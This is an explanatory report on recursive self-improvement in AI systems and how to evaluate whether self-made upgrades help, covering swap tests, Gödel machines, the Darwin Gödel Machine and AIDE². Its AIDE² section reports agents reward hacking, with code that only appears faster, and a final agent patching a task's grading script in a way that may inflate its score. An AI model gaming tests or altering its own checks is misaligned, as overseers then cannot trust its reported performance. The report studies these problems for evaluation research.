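# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the problem of evaluating a system's own upgrades

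## What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, including its ability to make further improvements. An AI system that makes a second system faster has improved it once. If the second system is also better at finding the next improvement, the process can reinforce itself. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of the time since. It has become a practical matter because AI companies now use their own best models to help build better ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported this practice after a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Researchers at these companies often work with a new model before the public can.

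Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the repetition that Good's argument relies on but does not spell out. The first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and everything else.

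*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion if new ideas become harder to find, or if another input, such as computing power or data, runs short. For example, if a machine becomes twice as fast at research but the next discovery takes three times the work, that discovery will take one and a half times as long as the last.

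The phrase came later. Cunningham and his co-authors credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it and plausibly with coining it in 2001. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he used it in a 2007 book chapter to mean self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks. In the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) and another a day later, Yudkowsky described an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. In his example, the AI is given the job of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Because it stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start the next job with a better memory.

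Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to stall or to run away, with very little chance of anything in between. He gave two examples of stalling. An optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, can compile itself, but it speeds up only once, perhaps by 50%, because the faster version contains no new optimisations. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then ran out of them. He had no example of a loop running away, but argued that one could from the pace of biological evolution and human science. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him, replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new channels for growth, so the question was how closely those precedents resembled an AI changing its own architecture.

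### Models, agents and the code around them

In this report, a model is a trained neural network, made up of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, a coding agent opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again.

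The harness is the code that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, trims the record of the work when it grows too long for the model to read, and stops the run when the budget is spent. The harness is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can also edit it.

To compare two versions of an agent, developers usually run both on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some tasks come with a verifier, a procedure that checks an output. Some verifiers are much stricter than others. A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, whereas software tests find only the faults that the people who wrote them thought to test for. Much useful work, such as a research plan or an explanation of a puzzling result, has no verifier, so developers often use a model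 judge, an AI model that scores the output of an AI system. Toner and colleagues report that AI developers use model judges on a massive scale to filter training data and to grade solutions that people would once have graded.

### One pass round the loop

The loop has four steps:

1. An improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, suggests a change to the current version.
2. The changed version takes a test.
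3. A rule decides whether to keep the change or discard it.
4. The process starts again from whichever version survived.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent solves 62 of 100 programming tasks, each checked by software tests. The agent receives a copy of its own harness, the logs of its 38 failures, and an instruction to propose one change. The logs show that on several tasks a failing test printed thousands of lines, which pushed the task description out of the text the model could still read. So the agent edits the harness to pass on only the last 50 lines of any output. The edited version attempts all 100 tasks again and solves 67.

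That 67 is the development score, the measurement the loop uses to decide which changes to keep. The promotion rule determines when a proposed version replaces the current one. Here the rule is simply to keep the version with the higher score, so the edited harness becomes the current one. In the second round, the agent adds a step in which the model must write a plan before it writes any code. This version scores 64, so the loop discards the change and starts the third round from the version that scored 67.

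Philipp Schmid's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes self-improvement from iteration. An agent that iterates reworks an output until it passes a test but starts the next task unchanged. Self-improvement changes the system itself, and the change persists into later tasks. The shortened logs persist, so they count as self-improvement, but the five additional solved tasks show only that the agent has become a better programmer.

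It is harder to tell whether the agent has also become a better improver. In the third round, the agent that studies the failures runs inside the edited harness, which also cuts off part of the long failure logs. Shorter logs may help it find the cause of a failure sooner and propose better changes. But the harness may also cut the line that explains the failure, in which case the agent has become worse at improving itself even though it programs better. The development score is 67 in both cases because it counts solved tasks. A separate experiment is needed to detect improver gain, which means that a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one when both have the same starting point and budget.

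### What a round can change

The harness is only one of the things open to change. Zhang and colleagues sort existing systems by the layer that they modify, from the text a model reads down to its weights and the code that organises its work. With the data, the improver and the evaluator added, the possibilities are these:

- Prompts and memory, meaning the instructions that the model reads and the notes or skills that it saves from earlier tasks. Changes here are cheap and easy to undo.
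- Harness code, as in the example. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own agent code and keeps an archive of the versions, belongs here.
- Training data. A model can write the problems, solutions or practice environments from which a later model learns. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have built alone.
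- Weights, which change when a system trains a model further, trains a new one, or alters the numbers directly.
- The improver: the instructions, code or model that produces the proposals, including its way of choosing what to try next.
- The evaluator, whether a benchmark, a set of tests or a model judge. After such a change the old and new scores are no longer comparable, and a rise from 67 to 75 can mean a better agent or an easier test. Schmid nevertheless treats this as the defining step of recursion: the system gets better at judging, and later rounds face a harder test that is still independent of the agent.

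The word "self" fits some of these changes poorly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the self is, and the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. In the coding example, a single program proposes the change and receives it. When a model writes training data for its successor, the improver and the improved system are two different models. In a company, the loop also includes the engineers who build the successor and the researchers who choose among experiments. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore treats recursion as a property of a whole research system, including its people, laboratories, computers and evaluation procedures, rather than of an isolated autonomous agent. That seems the better choice for now, because it allows a process to count as recursive while people still take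 part in it.

### Weak and strong senses

People who use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" agree that it involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but they disagree about how much feedback it takes. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of the most capable AI systems, found that some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no people.

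Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can depend on the definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase to signs, reported by the AI company Anthropic, that AI was helping to speed up AI research. By that definition, it is under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Both descriptions can be true of the same facts. Toner and colleagues report that observers similarly disagree about how to interpret those facts. Some see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see a change about as mundane as the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

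*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the phrase very broadly, covering cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the words "weak" and "strong" for another distinction. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance while the method of improvement stays fixed, and strong recursive self-improvement improves the method itself. Zhang and colleagues adopt this distinction. They class virtually all current self-improving models and agents as weak, and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong level.

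In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) reviewed the terminology from Good onwards and found that nobody had reused most of the terms after they were coined. In a later paper, he and his co-authors dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked instead about self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

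In the rest of this report, recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI and that the ability to make further improvements also rises. This is the definition given at the outset, and it lies between the extremes. A model that filters its successor's training data meets the weakest definition just by taking part. It meets this one only if the successor is better at filtering data or at some other part of building models. People may still be involved, and progress doesn't have to accelerate. Whether it does depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rising difficulty of the research.

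### Why each round needs an evaluation

Under any of these definitions, each round of the loop depends on judging whether the new version is better than the old one. An improver can have good reasons for a proposal and still be wrong, as with the planning step above, and the loop can detect the error only through the test. The next round builds on whatever the loop kept, so a harmful change that passes the test becomes part of the new baseline, and if it harmed the improver, later proposals suffer too. A good change that the test rejects never reaches the successor. In Burtsev's model, only the share of potential gains that survives the whole development process, including evaluation, becomes greater research ability, so a highly autonomous workflow can score badly on this measure if its outputs keep failing evaluation. Salvaggio cites a technical paper that treats every improvement loop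 as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. That claim is often reasonable for short programming tasks with thorough tests, although even the Darwin Gödel Machine, as Zhang and colleagues stress, depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. The claim is much harder to defend for agents that work for days on a research problem, where the result may be a finding that no test can score quickly or with certainty.

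## When a better system is also a better improver

An agent that gets better at programming does not always get better at improving itself, even though its harness is a program. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, that a process can produce a series of stronger agents while its way of producing them stays the same.

Experiments that use different models as improvers suggest that a model that is better at tasks is not always better at improving models. In *RSIGym* (2026), six AI agents each tried to improve the same model, with a budget of $500 per run. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.4528 on the overall index, slightly below its predecessor, Opus 5, at 0.4809, but the newer of two OpenAI models scored well above the older one. *RSI-Env* (2026) compared a model's attempts to improve itself with attempts by two stronger models, Astra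 and Sol, to improve it. In one setting, the model solved 18.0% of a set of command-line tasks after improving itself, 13.5% after Sol had improved it, and 6.7% after Astra had. On competition mathematics, it scored higher after Sol's work (70.0%) than after its own (60.0%). Effort may explain part of these results. In the other two settings, the model working on itself used at least 24 of its 30 hours, while Sol stopped after little more than one.

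Recursion requires a system's own successor to be better at producing successors than the system was, which is a more specific condition than a difference between two models.

### Five claims and their evidence

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about improvement loops, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
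|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and a grader that does not share the errors of the loop's own judge | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up over rounds | An audit of the version kept after each round, always on the same tasks | Development scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
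| Repeatability: fresh runs also produce gains | Two or more complete runs of the loop from the same start, each with an audit | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors | A swap test, which gives both improvers the same starting system and budget | A better final product, or the mere ability to edit the improver |
| Compounding: improver gains grow over time | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster |

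The coding agent's rise from 62 solved tasks to 67 does not yet establish any of these claims, because the loop used the same 100 tasks to choose the new version. Running both versions on fresh tasks would test whether the new version is a better coding agent. To test repeatability, the developers would have to rerun the whole loop from the original agent, since retesting the finished agent shows only how much its score varies.

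Development scores can poorly reflect whether gains accumulate. Chen and colleagues cite ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback data fell from 39.63% to 21.33%, but its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and three of the seven scores fell in the last round. Gains can also be hard to repeat. MedForge-RSI detects faked medical images, and in its developers' tests the best single run often failed to replicate.

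The five claims need not be met in order. A loop with a fixed improver can meet the first three, and many useful systems work this way. A later improver can also beat an earlier one from the same starting point, even if the run that produced it never accumulated any gains.

Even a system that can edit its own improver may not get better at improving itself. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction from Yi Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural if a change inherited from one round controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if the inherited change also leads to better successors, under comparable budgets and independent assessment. An agent that rewrites its own instructions for proposing changes is structurally recursive even if the new instructions are no better than the old ones.

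### How a swap test works

A swap test looks for effective recursion directly. In the coding example, it would compare the improver from before the first round with the improver from after it:

1. Save both improvers. The earlier one is the agent running in its original harness, and the later one is the agent running in the edited harness.
2. Make two identical copies of one starting system, here the original agent that solved 62 tasks.
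3. Let each improver work on its own copy, with the same budget.
4. Audit the two successors on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the averages.

Suppose the earlier improver's successors solve 66 fresh tasks on average and the later improver's solve 70. The later improver is better by four tasks from that starting point. It includes the harness edit from round one, but the system that both improvers work on must not, or the later improver would have a head start.

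Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected audited gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget. There is an improver gain at *s* if *g*(*s*, *I*<sub>later</sub>) is greater than *g*(*s*, *I*<sub>earlier</sub>). This can depend on *s*, because an improver might be good at repairing a crude agent but unable to improve a polished one. Researchers therefore need to say whether their result holds for one starting system or is an average over several.

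The starting systems must also be identical, which equal scores do not guarantee. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison in SwarmRSI, a system of cooperating research agents, because the later improver included parts of earlier solutions. They rejected another in Hyperagents because its developers had moved the agent that does the tasks along with the agent that improves it.

Budgets are hard to match because two improvers that each make 20 proposals can use very different amounts of computing power. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same paired design with matched budgets, and counts the total resources used separately. An improver can do better in the comparison without producing enough benefit to justify the resources spent developing it.

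### Why a single run cannot show improver gain

Swap tests take a lot of resources, but the history of an ordinary run is not a reliable substitute for measuring improver gain. If early rounds add one point each and later rounds add eight, the improver may have got better, or the system may have changed in ways that made it easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero. One could think of A as an empty file and B as an almost finished program in which a single bug makes every test fail. Any improver, early or late, has an expected gain of 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. Now suppose that a run has its earlier improver at A and its later improver at B:

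| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.1, observed | 0.1, never tried |
| State B | 0.8, never tried | 0.8, observed |

The run records a gain of 0.1 and then one of 0.8. The 0.7 difference comes entirely from the state, because the two improvers are equally good at A and equally good at B. Matching the scores would not have revealed this, since both states score zero.

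The two cells that the run never tried could hold different values. If the earlier improver gained 0.1 from either state and the later one gained 0.8 from either state, the later improver would be far better. The run would still record exactly the same numbers, so its data can't distinguish the two cases.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the state of the system determines which improver it has, each state appears in the data only with its own improver. The data are then always compatible with the choice of improver making no difference. More runs of the same kind don't help, because they only measure the same pairs of state and improver more precisely. An improver can also seem to be getting worse when it is getting better, because gains often shrink as a system approaches the top of a benchmark.

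The proof assumes that the improver can be detached from the rest of the system and that each state comes with exactly one improver. Real loops can break the second assumption, because random variation may leave two runs with the same system but different improvers. Such runs would provide some of the missing evidence. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted edits come close to meeting the second assumption. For these loops, someone has to try an improver on a system it did not come with, as in a swap test.

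### Evolving and frozen improvers

Many researchers use a different control. They run the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, and compare the final systems, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The comparison shows whether letting the improver change over a whole run leads to a better final system, which helps people decide how to build such a loop.

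If a run with an evolving improver beats a run with a frozen one, that doesn't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one. The two runs can diverge from the first round, so by round ten the two improvers are working on different programs. An early edit to the improver may happen to lead its run to a design with more room for improvement, where the original improver would have done just as well. The evolving run would then win, but a swap test at round ten would find no difference between the improvers.

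*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison. Its system can change a model's training data, harness or weights, and a further layer revises how the system chooses among these changes. After one full improvement cycle, the researchers copied the resulting system and had the original improver work on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget. Averaged over five runs, the revised improver added 7.2 points across four benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics, compared with 4.9 for the original. This is good evidence that the revision made the improver better at one starting point, on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

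Tan and colleagues then continued both paths to a fifth cycle. The total gain reached 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without them, and they describe the widening gap as compounding. This result is weaker than that of their swap test because the two improvers were no longer working on the same system after the second cycle, so the later cycles compare an evolving improvement process with a frozen one. The gain per cycle also fell on both paths, from 7.2 to 1.4 points with revisions and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. The revised path's per-cycle advantage therefore shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, whereas compounding would require the improver gains to grow.

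### An early swap test

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues ran a swap test in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), well before most of this work. Their improver was a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of another program, then returned the version with the highest score. Because the improver was itself a program, they could use it to improve its own code. They scored each new improver by the average quality of the programs it produced.

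The main task was to find a hidden rule in labeled strings of ten bits. Each label depended on whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones, but some labels were wrong. To measure the improver after every round, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the same starting program and tested the program it produced on fresh examples of the problem. The average score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

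They also took an improver that had gone through four rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 and tested it on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, but by very different margins. On a class of logic puzzles, its programs scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original's. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the scores were 22.1% and 20.6%.

An improver can become better at improving small programs, and that skill can carry over to other small programs. Zelikman and colleagues note that this does not guarantee it will be better at improving improvers. They also did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

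### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. They found 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

Of those 90 studies, 54 (60%) tested the product on tasks that had played no part in selection. Only 20 (22%) audited two or more complete reruns of the loop, and most of the others reported a single run or did not give the number of runs. Accumulation was checked more often than repeatability. Of the 45 studies that claimed it, 27 included audits across rounds or checkpoints.

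The largest gap was in the evidence for better improvers. Researchers claimed to have produced one in 26 studies, but they compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets in only 4. STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four. The third compared an original and a learned method for updating the same drawing skill, and the fourth compared two generations of a model as designers of workflows for other agents.

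Another 3 studies used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched, and 7 compared an evolving improver with a frozen one. Another 9 made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator instead of the improver, and 3 made none. The new procedure did better in 22 of the 23 studies that made any comparison, but most of these comparisons could not separate a gain in the improver from other causes.

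An AI assistant did the first pass of reading and classification for the census, and people checked only part of its work. When a human reader independently classified a random sample of 30 studies, the reader and the assistant disagreed on 177 points, and a third reader sided with the human on 174 of them. In the checked sample, 45% of the studies of self-described recursive systems had tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, so the full census figure of 60% is probably too high. The corresponding figure for audited reruns was 14%, also lower than in the full census.

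The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because a separate reader classified all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier classifications. The sample is still small, and Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 6% to 34% for the share. The two readings agreed on the design of the comparison in 81% of the 43 works both covered. Half of their 16 disagreements were only about whether the budgets matched.

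Searching by label also misses similar work that doesn't use the phrase. To check for this, Chen and colleagues examined 20 established works on self-improvement, most of them from outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had compared two improvers from identical starts. The 20 works were a selected set, so they cannot show how common the gap is elsewhere. The census also records only what researchers reported, and some may have run tests they left out of their papers.

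### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) introduces AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, and the "ignition test", a swap test on one of the agents AIDE² produced.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise, such as a model's accuracy. It edits the code until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new version attempts a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design, and is graded on data it could not see while working. The outer loop keeps the new version if its grade is the highest so far.

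The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 changes, and the loop accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Many of the accepted changes addressed familiar problems in agent design. For instance, the starting agent reread its full history at every step, while the final agent read a short summary. The final agent also divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its current best solution.

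The same human-built agent proposed all 99 changes. It edited each accepted version in the next round, but none of the versions did the editing during this run. The seven versions therefore provide evidence about the program and how changes to it accumulate, but not about whether a better version would also be a better improver.

Because the outer loop used the grade to choose among versions, the grade is a development score. Srikanth and colleagues therefore audited the agents on four outside benchmarks. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error:

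| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine learning (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
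| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final version, from step 85, is clearly better than the starting agent, and it matches or beats the human-built one on every benchmark. The weather result is especially interesting because none of the selection tasks resembled forecasting. The evidence that gains accumulate is weaker. The loop accepted two more rewrites between steps 47 and 85, but only the programming contests show a clear further gain, and the two versions are about equal on the other three benchmarks.

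Two further runs of the loop also accepted rewrites, two in one run and four in the other, which is some evidence that the result is repeatable. However, the audit on outside benchmarks covered only agents from the main run.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, then put the results into real training programs. They counted an attempt as reward hacking if the code had looked faster in isolation but crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speed advantage there. Although the loop had never selected for less reward hacking, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

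The grading script for one task failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it may account for some of the rise in the development score. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

The ignition test had two arms, both starting with the version from step 47. That version was also the improver in one arm, and the human-built agent was the improver in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

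The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 version as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The step-47 version got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so it may have been the more efficient improver. Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive because each arm had only three runs and the runs varied considerably. They said only that the step-47 version was not obviously worse as an improver.

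This case tests the idea that better agents make better improvers. The step-47 version beat the human-built agent on programming contests and machine learning, and the tasks used to select it included designing agents. But it showed no clear advantage at improving an agent over a long run, though it may still have had one. Both arms ended near 0.78 on average, and if little further improvement was possible from that starting point, two unequal improvers could have finished with about the same average grade.

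The final grades were also development scores, so even a clear win would have required auditing the successors. Settling the question would take more runs, with each run's final agent tested on outside benchmarks. The six runs already took 300 steps, about three times as many as the main run, and Srikanth and colleagues judged going further too expensive.

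## Proving that an upgrade is better, and testing it instead

A system could instead prove that a change is an improvement before making it, an older idea that is attractive when experiments take as many resources as the ignition test. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that would rewrite itself only after finding such a proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. Several later systems named after the Gödel machine also rewrite themselves, but they use a benchmark instead of a proof.

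### What the proof must contain

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its running time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

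The proof concerns expected utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*]

Here *s* is the machine's current state, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the current step and *T* is the last. The machine may make a rewrite only after proving that

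*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the current program)

The proof can draw only on axioms that the designers build in at the start, and on facts the machine reads from its own memory. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state
- the initial software, including the proof searcher
- rewards and costs, including the time spent looking for proofs
- the environment, or whatever the designers know about how it responds to the machine's outputs
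- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function.

The searcher only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either one. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this saves more time than the rewrite takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

### Why an accepted rewrite is optimal

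If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search, so the utility of keeping that program includes any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose one rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 100 to 110, but by waiting a little the machine could expect to find another worth 150. Keeping the current program is then worth almost 150, so the inequality is false for the first rewrite and the machine can't prove it. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it is relative to those axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, so an accepted rewrite is not necessarily the best possible program.

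The same inequality covers changes to the proof searcher, the part of the machine that finds improvements. Such a change affects every later rewrite, and the utility includes all of those effects up to the end of the machine's life. A single proof therefore serves as both an audit and a swap test. Requiring this proof also protects the machine's goal, because the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the current one.

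### Why learned systems can't use it

The machine has to ignore some good rewrites because it can't prove that they are improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no procedure can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. Schmidhuber was untroubled by such limits because they concern infinite classes of problems, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime, and because people can't prove unprovable statements either. He seems right that these theorems leave room for many useful proofs, but finding those proofs also faces more practical obstacles.

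One problem is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and it gives each a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. This search is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The machine could reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

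The axioms are a harder problem. To prove that the coding agent's edit, which shortened its logs to the last 50 lines, raises expected utility, the machine would need to derive how a model with billions of weights responds to shorter logs, and to know what tasks people will give it. The arithmetic inside the model is fully specified, so in principle the machine could reason about it, but nobody can write down the range of tasks. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by letting the axioms state only that the environment belongs to some set of possibilities. But if that statement is wrong, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is good. Better theorem provers would speed up the search, but they wouldn't supply an accurate description of the world.

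Schmidhuber had earlier used measurement instead of proof in his success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid changes that had not been followed by a higher rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, partly because a machine with a single lifetime may be unable to test its policies. If evaluating a policy takes that whole lifetime, the machine can test only one and has no time left to use the result. Developers now avoid this problem by copying an agent, resetting the test environment and trying again.

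### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one set-up may confuse it in another. Their system builds an archive of coding agents, beginning with a simple one, and repeats four steps:

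1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight is

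*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weaker agents can therefore still be selected, which is useful because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent from one run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

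The experiments used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The underlying language model stayed fixed throughout, so the system could change only the code around it. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one part of the design altered. After 80 rounds, the best agents scored as follows:

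| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad edit weakened the only agent available to make the next one. Letting the improver change also appears to have helped, but comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one can't isolate improver gain. The budgets differed too. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run with a frozen improver or no archive cost about $10,000.

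These are all development scores, and the gain on Polyglot was smaller when the agents were tested on the full benchmark. The starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the final one 30.7%, a rise of 16.5 points instead of 24. The full benchmark includes the tasks used for selection, so the rise on unseen tasks was probably even smaller. The improvement does seem repeatable, since three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% on the selection tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

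Most of the useful edits were ordinary engineering. For instance, the starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files, but its descendants could view a few lines and replace a piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. The result on SWE-bench was close to that of a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks.

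Some of these improvements carried over well. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the agent developed on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the same model in the starting agent. The agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting agent's share. The improvements in the agent developed on Polyglot carried over less well. It solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and raised the Polyglot scores of two other models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Its edits may have mostly compensated for weaknesses in the model it was developed with.

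The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Darwin Gödel Machine in a line of systems that starts with Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while it runs, and continues with the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better will also edit itself better. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only a weak relationship between an agent's own score and the best score among its descendants. They therefore judge a potential parent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is simply the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

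estimated potential = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose that agent A passed 6 of 10 tests but its children passed 3 of 30. Together, A and its children form a clade that passed 9 of 40 tests, or 22.5%. Agent B passed 4 of 10, but its children passed 18 of 30, so its clade passed 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and picks the highest draw, so a clade with few results still gets chosen sometimes.

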